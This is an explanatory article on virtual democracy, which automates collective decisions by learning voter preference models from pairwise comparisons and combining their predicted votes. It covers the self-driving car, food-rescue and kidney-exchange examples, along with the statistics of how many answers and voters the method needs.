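# Virtual democracy: collective decisions from simulated votes

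## What is virtual democracy, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Virtual democracy is a method for automating decisions that a group of people would otherwise vote on. Each member answers a limited number of questions about example cases, and a computer uses the answers to learn a model of that person's preferences. When a new decision comes up, the models predict how every member would vote, and a voting rule combines the predicted votes into one choice. The method belongs to computational social choice, the field that studies algorithms for turning many people's preferences into a collective decision. Researchers proposed it for ethical decisions by machines, such as the choice a self-driving car faces in an unavoidable crash, and then tried it for distributing donated food.

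412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, faces that problem every day. When a shop or canteen offers food that will soon expire, an employee called a dispatcher chooses one recipient from among hundreds of food pantries, shelters and other organisations, and a volunteer drives the food there. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations on a busy day. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient spares volunteers a long drive but can leave poorer neighbourhoods with less. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff all have a stake in how the charity balances these interests. They could vote on where the food should go, but it would be impractical to hold a vote for every donation.

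In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues give three reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer. There may be no time to consult anyone, as in the car crash. Each decision may be too small to bother a person with, even though thousands of them matter together, as with food donations. Or the moral question may be hard to separate from a calculation that exceeds human ability.

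The computer still needs some standard to decide by. Philosophers have argued over ethical principles for centuries without producing a specification that an engineer could program. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes using the combined opinions of many people instead. The vote is meant as a fallback, which a self-driving car would use only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law gives no answer.

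### The procedure, step by step

The organisers first collect pairwise comparisons by showing each voter two alternatives and asking which is better. An alternative is one of the options in the decision, and the system represents it as a list of features. For the food charity, an alternative is a possible recipient, and its features include the travel time from the donor, the number of clients it serves, the poverty rate in its neighbourhood and the weeks since its last donation. A voter might have to choose between a pantry ten minutes away that received food last week and a shelter forty minutes away that has received nothing for three months. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports roughly 100 answers per voter in this project.

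A computer learns a voter model for each person from these answers. In both the car project and the food project, the basic model is a list of weights, one for each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives an alternative's typical score for that person. The learning algorithm finds the weights that make the person's recorded answers most probable. Someone who puts need first gets a large weight on the poverty rate, while a volunteer who dislikes long drives gets a strongly negative weight on travel time. Because the weights apply to features rather than named charities, the model can also score recipients the person has never heard of.

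When a donation comes in, the computer predicts how each voter would rank the recipients. It uses each voter's model to score every recipient on its current features, then sorts the scores into a full ranking of hundreds of recipients. The same pantry can rank high one day and low the next, because a delivery resets the time since its last donation.

A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings into one. In his Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026), who worked on both projects, describes the food system as a decision-support tool that suggests recipients to the charity.

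Noothigattu and colleagues add a step between learning and prediction. Their car would have a split second to decide, too little time to run a separate model for each of 1.3 million voters, so they average the models' weights in advance into one summary model and consult only that. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that this shortcut can underweight minority preferences. Kahng and colleagues skip the step because the food charity has only a few dozen voters and doesn't need split-second decisions.

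### From many rankings to one decision

Combining rankings is an old problem in social choice theory, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of how to aggregate voters' possibly conflicting preferences into a compromise. The input is a profile, the collection of all the voters' rankings. Virtual democracy involves two profiles. The true profile holds the rankings people actually have, and the predicted profile holds the rankings their models produce. Only the predicted profile is available when the decision is made.

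A voting rule is a procedure that takes a profile and returns a collective ranking or a winner. The food project uses the Borda count. With *m* alternatives, each voter gives *m* − 1 points to the top one, *m* − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero, so an alternative earns one point for every alternative that the voter places below it. Lee and colleagues illustrate the rule with two voters and three possible allocations, a, b and c:

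| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 ranks a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 ranks b, c, a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Borda score | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The collective ranking is b, a, c. Voter 1 prefers a, but voter 2 ranks a last, and both rank b fairly high.

Other rules use head-to-head majorities, where one alternative beats another if more than half of the voters rank it higher. In the example neither a nor b beats the other, since the two voters split. Suppose instead that there are five voters, three who rank like voter 1 and two who rank like voter 2. Then a beats both b and c by three votes to two, and b beats c by five to zero, so the head-to-head majorities give the ranking a, b, c. On the same ballots, the Borda count still puts b first, with 7 points against 6 for a and 2 for c, because two voters rank a last.

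Majorities can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose a third voter, who ranks c, a, b, joins voters 1 and 2. Two of the three voters now prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Each alternative loses to one of the others, which is called a majority cycle. The Borda count gives each alternative 3 points, a three-way tie. When no cycle or tie occurs, a large family of rules returns the same ranking as the majorities. Social choice theorists call these pairwise-majority consistent rules, and they include many well-known methods, such as those of Kemeny, Copeland and Schulze.

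Impossibility results going back to the economist Kenneth Arrow's work of 1951 show that no voting rule is perfect, and the best choice usually depends on the setting. Virtual democracy adds a difficulty that ordinary elections do not have, because its ballots contain prediction errors. Kahng and colleagues therefore look for rules that are likely to produce the same outcome from the predicted votes as from the true ones, and on that test they favour the Borda count.

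### Where the idea came from

In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) expected people and machines to make many decisions together and asked how ethical principles could enter into them. One possibility they raised was to treat the principles as the preferences of an extra "dummy agent" that takes part alongside the others. They also pointed out that a political election usually has many voters and few candidates, whereas a decision system, like the food charity's later one, may have few voters and a very large number of candidates, each a combination of features.

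The idea of predicting people's votes, which Greene and colleagues did not propose, appears a year later in a parenthesis in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper by Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017). They note that people disagree about which moral factors matter, and that an AI system could deal with this by following one particular person or group, by keeping to the values that everyone shares, or by "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives". They also argue that a machine trained on human judgments can be morally better than humans, for example because individual people's idiosyncratic mistakes "are washed out in the aggregate". This works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but a prejudice that most of the voters share would still affect the result.

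Noothigattu and colleagues turned the suggestion into a working system. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. The dataset contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each, and the researchers learned a separate voter model for each person. The system can choose among any finite set of crash outcomes that its 23 features can describe. The researchers could not check whether it chooses as the 1.3 million people would have, because nobody knows how a real vote among them would turn out. They could only test whether the model that summarizes the individual voter models agreed with them.

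### The kidney exchange study

In parallel, Freedman and colleagues worked on kidney exchanges. A patient who needs a kidney may have a willing donor, but the donor often has the wrong blood type. An exchange lets such pairs trade donors, and an algorithm searches for the set of trades that gives the most transplants. When several sets tie, the standard algorithm picks one arbitrarily. The researchers wanted to use ordinary people's moral judgments to break these ties.

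The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, which facts about a patient ought to count. Age ranked first, followed by behaviour that affects health and by general health. The researchers used these to build eight patient profiles, combining two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). Another 289 people then saw all 28 pairs of profiles and decided for each pair who should get the kidney. They chose the young, healthy light drinker in 94.0% of the comparisons involving that profile, and the old heavy drinker with a history of cancer in 6.4%.

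To turn these choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise comparisons. It gives each profile *i* a score *p*ᵢ, and the probability of choosing *i* over *j* is *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). The altered algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the solution with the highest total score among those that reach that number. In 20 simulations of five years each, the original and altered algorithms both matched about 61.7% of patient–donor pairs, but the altered one matched pairs with the top profile nearly twice as often as pairs with the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, so the scores greatly changed some patients' chances even though they were used only to break ties.

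This system combines all 8,092 answers into one set of scores, without modeling individual respondents or holding a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues point this out and also object to using the scores to measure social benefit, since choosing a young patient over an old one 90% of the time does not mean that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues partly answer this objection by using the weights only to break ties. They did so because their respondents never had to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the matches in their simulations hardly changed, so the results depended on the order of the profiles rather than the size of the gaps between them. They present the study as a proof of concept and do not recommend its weights for a real exchange, which would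 need input from patients, donors, surgeons and others. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) still counts the kidney study as virtual democracy, along with the car and food charity examples. A stricter definition that requires a model of each voter would exclude it, though the approach is closely related.

### The name and later uses

The name dates from 2019, when Kahng and colleagues called the learned models virtual voters and the approach virtual democracy. The early systems all required alternatives that could be described in a table of features. More recent work applies the idea to written opinions and policy proposals. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) describes how online consultation platforms such as Polis and Remesh let thousands of people submit statements, which are too many for any participant to read, and increasingly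 use models to predict the votes that participants didn't cast. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), researchers further trained six language models on political preferences people expressed during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, and tested how well the models could predict such preferences. They envision a system in which each citizen controls a personal software agent that could vote on their behalf.

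### What the method takes for granted

All of these systems rest on the same five assumptions.

- People's preferences are stable enough for today's answers to hold at the time of a later decision, although Conitzer and colleagues note that the wording of a dilemma, or even the order in which people meet several of them, can change what they choose.
- The features capture what matters to the voters, which is open to dispute in the Moral Machine data, where gender and profession appear but the probability and degree of harm do not.
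- The voter models are accurate enough, as they seem to be at the food charity, where they predict about 90% of comparisons correctly, whereas *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* treats 13 answers per person as too few and models whole countries instead.
- The errors do not all point one way, since opposite errors tend to cancel in the count and shared ones add up, and *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* shows that models of comparable accuracy can differ substantially in how well they preserve the overall pattern of opinion.
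- The right people answered the questions, which at the food charity meant donors, volunteers, employees and the staff of pantries and shelters, but not the clients who eat the food.

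## How is a model of one voter learned?

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly showed more than 400 people the same six pairs of kidney patients for up to two weeks. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. A single fixed ranking cannot reproduce inconsistent answers, so the car and food projects used a kind of model that allows for them.

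### Random utility models

In a random utility model, each alternative has a typical value for the person, and random noise shifts that value each time the person considers it. To choose between two alternatives, the person draws a value for each and takes the higher one. To rank many, the person draws a value for each and sorts the alternatives from highest to lowest. Alternatives with very different typical values nearly always come out in the same order, while alternatives with similar values often swap places.

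The versions of the model differ in the distribution of the noise. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the person's value for alternative *x* on a given occasion is a draw from a normal distribution with mean μₓ (the typical value of *x*) and variance 1/2. The variance is 1/2 by convention, so that the difference between two independent draws has variance 1, which keeps the formulas short.

The Plackett–Luce model uses the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The difference between two Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution, so with noise of scale 1 the chance of choosing *x* over *z* is 1 / (1 + e^−(μₓ − μ_z)). If we write *p*ₓ for e^μₓ, this becomes *p*ₓ / (*p*ₓ + *p*_z), the Bradley–Terry formula from the kidney exchange study.

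The two versions differ little for pairs, because the normal and logistic curves almost coincide after rescaling. The versions differ more when a person picks a favourite from three or more alternatives. Under Plackett–Luce, adding a third option never changes the ratio between the other two options' chances of being the favourite, whereas under Thurstone–Mosteller it can. The car and food projects both use normal noise.

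### From answers to weights

The typical value is the weighted sum of features introduced earlier. Noothigattu and colleagues write it as μₓ = β·x, where *x* is the alternative's list of features and β is the voter's list of weights.

The chance that the voter chooses *x* over *z* follows in three steps:

1. The voter chooses *x* when the draw for *x* exceeds the draw for *z*, that is, when the difference between them is positive.
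2. That difference is normal, with mean β·x − β·z = β·(x − z) and variance 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.
3. A normal variable with mean *d* and variance 1 is positive with probability Φ(*d*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The chance of choosing *x* is therefore Φ(β·(x − z)).

In an invented example, a volunteer at the food charity chooses between two recipients, each described by the drive in half-hours and the months since its last donation. The volunteer's weights on these are β = (−1, 0.5). Recipient *x* = (1, 2) is half an hour away and has waited two months, while recipient *z* = (2, 3) is an hour away and has waited three. The typical value of *x* is −1 + 1 = 0 and that of *z* is −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. The difference is 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so the volunteer picks *x* about 69% of the time.

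In practice the weights are unknown and the answers are known, so the computer works backwards. Suppose the voter chose alternative *X*ⱼ over *Z*ⱼ in question *j*, for *n* questions. If the noise in one answer is independent of the noise in the others, the probability of the whole set of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

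L(β) = log Φ(β·(X₁ − Z₁)) + … + log Φ(β·(Xₙ − Zₙ))

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the β that makes this sum largest. An answer's term in the sum is lower when the weights make that answer less probable. With the weights (−1, 0.5) in the example, the term is −0.37, the natural logarithm of 0.69, if the volunteer chose *x*. If the volunteer chose *z*, the term is −1.18, so other weights could raise it by more.

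The search is easy because L is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. The logarithm of Φ is concave, and it remains so when its input is a linear expression. Adding several such terms also gives a concave function. A concave function has no lower peaks where a search can get stuck, so an algorithm that keeps increasing L approaches the best possible value. This made it practical to fit 1.3 million separate models to the Moral Machine data.

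Even with concavity, a best β may not exist. If some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, doubling the weights makes every answer more probable, so the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow and never reaches a maximum. This happens easily when a voter has given fewer answers than there are weights, as was typical in the Moral Machine data. The usual remedies are to penalise large weights or to use information from other voters.

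### What the weights mean

The direction of β, or the ratios between its weights, describes how the person trades one feature against another. The volunteer's weights of −1 and 0.5 mean that an extra half-hour of driving cancels out two extra months of waiting. These ratios depend on the units. If the drive were measured in minutes instead of half-hours, the same preference would give it a weight of −1/30, so a small weight does not by itself show that a feature matters little.

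The length of β (the overall size of the weights) describes how consistently the person chooses. Doubling the volunteer's weights leaves every trade-off unchanged but raises the chance of choosing *x* from 69% to 84%. Halving them lowers it to 60%. Because the model fixes the amount of noise in advance, a person who answers erratically gets small weights.

In the food project, only the direction of a voter's weight vector affects the rankings, because sorting recipients by their typical values gives the same order whatever the vector's length. The length also matters in the car project, where each voter's model assigns probabilities to the possible rankings and smaller weights spread the probability more evenly among them.

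A short β can have several causes. The person may have answered carelessly or followed a consideration that is missing from the features. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, also distinguish being indifferent from being torn. Someone may not care whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, while someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers may care intensely about both sides and be unable to decide. A random utility model can only represent both people as being near 50–50, so it cannot distinguish them.

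### Rules that people write themselves

People can also state their weights directly. In the food project, Lee and colleagues let participants write a scoring rule by assigning points to each feature. A written rule can include exceptions and hard limits, which a plain weighted sum cannot, and it does not have to be inferred from scattered answers. But people must know their own trade-offs to write one, and the rule includes no estimate of how consistently they would follow it.

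The researchers meant the two methods to support each other. Answering comparisons would show participants a range of cases, writing the rule would make them spell out the policy they had been forming, and further comparisons would let them test the rule. Participants then saw both models with examples of their decisions and chose the one that represented them better.

### Models that share information between voters

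Fitting each voter separately ignores similarities between voters. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses a hierarchical model, which treats each person's weights as a draw from a distribution for the whole group. The computer estimates the group's average weights, how widely people differ on each feature, and which weights tend to go together. If people who put a high value on saving infants usually also put a high value on saving pregnant women, a voter's answer about infants is also evidence of how much that voter values saving pregnant women.

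In such a model, a voter who has given few answers gets weights close to the group average, and each further answer moves the weights towards values that fit that person's own choices. Kim and colleagues also reduced the number of weights by replacing the 20 Moral Machine characters with more general features such as "old", "female" and "doctor". An answer about an old man then also gave information about how the voter values an old woman.

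The hierarchical model was tested on people drawn from a pool of 10,000 Moral Machine respondents, using each person's first eight answers for fitting and the remaining five for testing. Its predictions improved as the sample grew from 4 people to 128. A model fitted to each person separately did not improve, because it could not use other people's answers. The hierarchical model also predicted better than one that gave everybody the same weights, so eight answers per person were enough to detect individual differences.

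Sharing data between voters' models makes a voter with unusual opinions and few answers look more like the majority than they are, which is a problem in a system that is supposed to count each person's own view. The effect weakens as the voter answers more questions, and with enough answers a separate model for each person can do well. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, each participant answered 60 comparisons per session over three to five sessions. Neural networks trained on one person at a time made fewer errors than GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's pooled answers. The two approaches used different kinds of model, so pooling may not account for the whole gap.

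### Models of how people decide

A weighted sum assumes that each unit of a feature always counts the same, so going from no children to one matters as much as going from one to two, whatever the patient's other features. People often use simpler rules. In earlier interviews about kidney allocation, some treated the number of dependents as a yes-or-no question, and some just counted how many features favoured each patient.

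Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model with room for such habits. It works in two stages. An "editing rule" for each feature first converts the raw value into a score. The rule can be a straight line, a threshold, a curve that flattens out, or zero for a feature the person ignores. The model then adds up the scores and compares the totals:

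P(x over z) = σ( [h₁(x₁) + … + h_d(x_d)] − [h₁(z₁) + … + h_d(z_d)] )

Here *hᵢ* is the editing rule for feature *i*, *d* is the number of features, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability. If every editing rule is a straight line, this is the ordinary linear model, which is called Thurstone–Mosteller when σ is the normal curve Φ and Bradley–Terry when σ is logistic. A more flexible version lets the value of one feature change the editing rules for the others.

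The researchers tested the model on two existing sets of kidney decisions, with 15 people answering about 383 comparisons each and 40 people answering about 330 each. They also invented five decision-makers who followed simple rules of the kind people had reported, and generated 1,000 comparisons for each. They fitted a separate model to every person on 70% of the answers, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times with different splits. The average accuracies were:

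| Model | 15 people | 40 people | 5 simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear model (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model predicted real people's decisions at most one percentage point more accurately than the linear model, a difference well within the standard deviation of about five points. Its lead was clearer on simulated decision-makers, but that result is less informative because the researchers had given them habits that the two-stage model can represent. The linear model's assumption about how people think may be wrong and still barely reduce its accuracy.

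The stronger argument for the two-stage model is that a person can inspect it. For one participant, it showed that the number of dependents and the amount of alcohol mattered most and that past crimes hardly mattered. Extra decades of life counted only for patients without dependents, and having one dependent was worth almost as much as having two. The two-stage model correctly predicted 78% of this participant's choices, compared with 76% for the linear model. The linear model showed only which features mattered most and least. Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand two-stage models or trust them more.

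Even a flexible scoring model judges each alternative on its own features, but Flanigan and Si point out that some priorities concern the pattern of decisions as a whole. A volunteer may want every neighbourhood to get its proper share of the food, so the right destination for today's donation depends on where the others go. When asked to choose between two recipients, this volunteer has to guess where the other donations will go. Flanigan and Si prove that, for the strongest such priorities, no number of these comparisons can reveal that the person holds them. A well-chosen feature can capture part of the concern, as the time since the last donation does at the food charity.

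### Testing a voter model

The standard test is to hide some of a person's answers, fit the model to the rest, and count how many of the hidden answers it predicts correctly. Guessing would get 50% right. The test uses hidden answers because a model with many weights can reproduce the answers it was fitted to without having learned anything general.

A model's accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. Keswani and colleagues measure a pair's difficulty by how close the person's fitted scores for the two alternatives are, and they found that people's own answers were less stable on harder pairs, which limits how accurate any model can be. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, even someone who knew the volunteer's exact weights could predict 98% of answers when the typical values differ by 2, but only 60% when they differ by 0.25. An accuracy of 90% may therefore reflect a good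 model or an easy set of questions. Many randomly chosen test pairs will be easy, but the choice between the two best recipients for a donation is likely to be hard.

Counting correct predictions also treats a prediction of 51% the same as one of 99%. A stricter test checks whether people choose *x* about 69% of the time when the model gives it a 69% chance. Response times offer some indirect evidence. Kim and colleagues examined 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans and found that people took longer over dilemmas that their model rated as close to 50–50, although they had not used response times to fit the model.

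Average accuracy across voters can hide the people whose choices a model predicts poorly. Keswani and colleagues identified 153 participants whose answers to repeated questions and fitted models were both less stable than the median. The neural networks' error rate for this group was 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 participants who were stable on both measures. The unstable group's errors also tended to increase with the number of questions answered since the training session. A test that mixes early and late answers at random would not show this increase, so a system meant for later decisions needs testing on later answers.

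The largest gap is between predicting pairs and predicting rankings. A ranking of 300 recipients contains 44,850 pairs, and a model that gets 90% of them right gets 4,485 wrong. Errors in the middle of the ranking may not affect who gets the food, but errors near the top could. Only 45 of the pairs, about one in a thousand, are between two of the voter's ten favourites, so a test on 30 random pairs would most likely include none of them. Kim, Keswani, Cousins and their colleagues all tested their models on pairs. A more direct test would be to have people rank a short list of strong candidates and compare each person's ranking with the model's.

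## How many answers and how many voters are needed?

A virtual democracy needs enough answers from each person to model that person accurately, and enough people to represent the larger population. A thousand answers from each of 20 volunteers would give excellent models of those volunteers but reveal little about the rest of Pittsburgh, while one answer from each of 20,000 residents would cover the city but be too little to build a usable model of any one resident.

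### Answers per person

If a voter's answers contain no noise, each answer rules out every list of weights that would have produced the opposite answer. How many random comparisons does it take before every remaining list predicts the voter's answers well?

Suppose each of the *d* weights can take one of five values, which makes 5^d possible lists. Call a list bad if it mispredicts more than a fraction ε of comparisons. A bad list matches a random answer with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives *n* answers with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most 5^d bad lists, so the chance that any of them survives is at most 5^d · e^(−εn). Keeping this chance below δ requires

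n ≥ (d · ln 5 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For an error of 10% and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives 159 answers with 8 features and 400 with 23. Real weights can take any value, but the pattern stays the same. *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (2025) gives the general result from learning theory that, up to a logarithmic factor, the sample must be about (D + log(1/δ))/ε, where D measures how flexible the class of models is. For a weighted sum of *d* features, D is about *d*, so, as a rule of thumb, a linear model needs on the order of d/ε noise-free comparisons. The rule covers unfavourable cases, so a typical voter may need to answer fewer.

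Noise increases the number of answers needed. One wrong prediction no longer rules out a list of weights, because the voter may have answered inconsistently with their usual judgment. The computer has to compare how often different lists are right, and a frequency estimated from *n* answers has a random error of order 1/√n. Halving the error then takes about four times as many answers instead of twice as many, so the number needed rises from about d/ε towards d/ε².

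By this standard the Moral Machine data are very sparse, with about 14 answers per person for 23 weights. Any change to the weights that leaves β·(x − z) the same in all 14 questions fits the answers equally well, and there are at least nine independent changes like this. One of them never affects predictions, because the 23rd feature, the number of characters, is the sum of 20 others. The others can change the predictions for new dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few for truly accurate voter models, and suggest models that share information between voters as a remedy.

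The food charity was in a much better position, with up to 100 answers per person for seven or eight features. With 100 answers and eight features, the d/ε rule gives an estimated error of about 8%, close to the 10% that Lee and colleagues observed. The match is partly luck, since the rule leaves out noise and constant factors.

### A simulated learning curve

An organiser cares less about each model than about whether the group ends up with the right decision. To measure this, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated voters whose true weights they knew. In the main experiment, 20 voters judged alternatives with 10 features, and their weights varied around a shared average. Each voter answered random comparisons with some noise, and the computer fitted a model to each voter's answers. The researchers then took 100 test decisions between five alternatives and checked whether the Borda count picked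 the same winner from the learned models as from the true ones. They averaged the results over 50 runs and repeated the experiment with one setting changed at a time:

| Setting | Correct winner, 30 answers each | Correct winner, 100 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 alternatives | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters instead of 20 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 alternatives instead of 5 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
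| 20 features instead of 10 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

In the main setting, more than tripling the number of answers cut the share of wrong winners from 15.7% to 7.6%. Doubling the number of features raised the share to 11.8% with 100 answers.

These percentages measure how often the group's choice was right, not how accurate the individual models were. With 40 voters instead of 20, the group's choice was right more often because the models' separate errors partly cancelled out. The individual models were no more accurate, since each voter still gave 30 answers.

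The simulated conditions also favored the method. The voters followed exactly the type of model that the computer was fitting. At the settings used, they would contradict their own typical rankings in only about 6% of random comparisons, the low end of the 6% to 20% that Keswani and colleagues measured in real people. The simulated voters were the whole electorate, so the results contain no error from asking too few people.

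### How many people represent a population

Suppose that a share *p* of a large population prefers recipient a to recipient b, and an organiser asks *n* people chosen at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, limits the chance that the share in the sample, p̂, is off by *t* or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

An estimate within five percentage points with 95% confidence requires *t* = 0.05 and a right-hand side of at most 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 740 people. The formula does not include population size, so 740 people are enough for a city or a continent. Pollsters usually quote about 385 for the same precision because they use a normal approximation, while Hoeffding's bound holds for every *p* and every sample size.

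A ranking depends on many majorities at once. If there are *K* pairs of alternatives, the organiser can allow each pair a failure probability of 0.05/K, and the chance that any of them fails then stays below 5%. The required sample becomes ln(2K/0.05) / (2t²):

| Alternatives | Pairs | People needed for all majority shares to be within five points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 738 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,199 |
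| 15 | 105 | 1,669 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 2,880 |

The number of people needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of *K*. The number of opinions needed grows much faster, because each of the 2,880 people would have to compare all 44,850 pairs. No one would answer that many questions, but a voter model can predict their answers.

Whether five points is precise enough depends on how close the vote is. If 70% of the population prefers a, a sample of 47 is enough to identify the majority with 95% confidence. If only 51% does, the bound requires more than 18,000 people. An organiser rarely knows the margin beforehand. *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections* (2026) describes a method that questions random voters in rounds and stops once there is enough statistical evidence to name the winner, which happens sooner when the margin is wide.

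All of this assumes a random sample. Moral Machine's 1.3 million visitors chose to come to the website, and recruiting more volunteers would not correct for the people who stayed away. If the visitors had been a random sample, Hoeffding's bound would put any majority share within about 0.12 percentage points of the population's. The food charity's few dozen voters were not a random sample of Pittsburgh either, but if the charity treats them as the whole electorate, there is no sampling error.

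Adding more people also doesn't remove errors that the voter models make on average. Suppose 60% of voters prefer option a, and the models get 10% of each side wrong. The predicted share for a is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, however many people take part, so a still has a majority. If the models instead misread 20% of a's supporters and none of its opponents, the predicted share is 48%, and a larger sample makes the system more likely to choose the wrong winner.

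### Splitting a fixed number of questions

An organiser who can pay for 2,000 answers could put 100 questions to each of 20 people, ten to each of 200, or one to each of 2,000. For random samples of these sizes, Hoeffding's bound puts a single majority share within about 30, 10 and 3 percentage points of its true value, respectively, not counting any error in the models. The best split depends on what the organiser wants to learn.

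One answer per person is enough to learn what the population wants on average. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* for voters who score alternatives by a weighted sum. The organiser asks each person to compare two alternatives, *x* and *z*, whose difference *x* − *z* points in a random direction. If the person prefers *x*, the computer records that difference. For any one voter, the recorded differences would on average point in the direction of that voter's weights. Averaging over many voters and rescaling therefore gives the population's average weights, and about *d*/ε² people are enough to estimate these to within ε, where *d* is the number of weights. The organiser can then use the average weights to calculate each alternative's average utility and pick the alternative with the highest.

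The same data cannot show how much people disagree. If half the voters want food to go to large organisations and the other half want exactly the opposite, every question splits the population 50–50, just as it would if the voters were divided over long and short drives instead. With two answers per person, the organiser can see which opinions go together, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues show that this is enough in principle to recover the full distribution of preferences. Measuring only the spread still takes about d/ε² people, up to a logarithmic factor. Finer detail requires far more people. For the third moment, which captures lopsidedness, their bound grows with d² when each person answers three questions but with roughly d¹¹ when each answers two.

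These results depend on strong assumptions. The organiser must be able to construct a comparison in any direction, which is hard when the alternatives are real charities. The model also gives every voter's weights the same length, which assumes that everyone cares equally about the decision. An average is also a poor substitute for a vote when opinions are divided, which is a reason to collect more answers from each person.

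### Learning one rule from many people

Zhang and Conitzer (2019) analyze the number of voters and the number of answers per voter together in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments*. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, a learning algorithm's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Zhang and Conitzer assume there is one correct rule for deciding cases. Each of *m* people has a personal rule, a noisy copy of the correct one, and uses it to answer ℓ random questions. The algorithm tries to recover the correct rule from these answers.

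The simplest method pools all the answers and picks the rule that contradicts the fewest of them. If the correct rule is one of *C* candidates, this works with probability 1 − δ when, leaving out constants,

- the number of people *m* is about log(C/δ) · s²/α²
- the total number of answers *mℓ* is about log(C/δ) / α²

Here α is how much closer people's rules are, on average, to the correct rule than to any other candidate, and *s* measures how much their rules vary from person to person. The proof applies Hoeffding's bound twice, first to the difference between the sampled people's answers and their full views, and then to the difference between those people and the population. It then allows for all *C* candidates at once, as in the calculation for many pairs.

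Since *s* is never larger than 1/2, one answer per person is always sufficient if there are enough people. When people hold similar rules, *s* is small, and the organiser can recruit fewer people and ask each of them more questions. But for a linear rule whose weights are all +1 or −1, Zhang and Conitzer prove that a minimum number of people is necessary even if the algorithm knows everyone's personal rule completely, so extra answers cannot make up for too few people.

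They also analyse a method closer to virtual democracy, which learns a separate rule for each person and then takes a majority vote on each case. In the same linear setting, with random yes-or-no features, the number of answers that guarantees success grows roughly as *d*² for pooling and *d*^3.5 for separate rules. An algorithm designed for the setting needs roughly *d* answers, up to a logarithmic factor. Separate rules need more answers than pooling because the guarantee requires learning every person's rule exactly before the vote. These are upper bounds, so the methods may need fewer answers in practice.

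The comparison favours pooling partly because it assumes that voters disagree only by mistake. Zhang and Conitzer note that the single correct rule may be "merely a useful fiction". That fiction is reasonable for judges marking the same exam, but a volunteer who minds long drives and a pantry manager who puts poverty first may want different things.

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, drops the correct rule and asks for the policy that agrees with the population most often. The data are random pairs of a person and an issue, each recording that person's view of that issue. For yes-or-no issues, the method chooses the policy that matches the most recorded views, from a limited set of allowed policies. The danger is overfitting: a flexible enough set will contain a policy that matches the sample by chance and does badly on everything else. To guard against this, the sample must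 have a size of about

(V/ε²) · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

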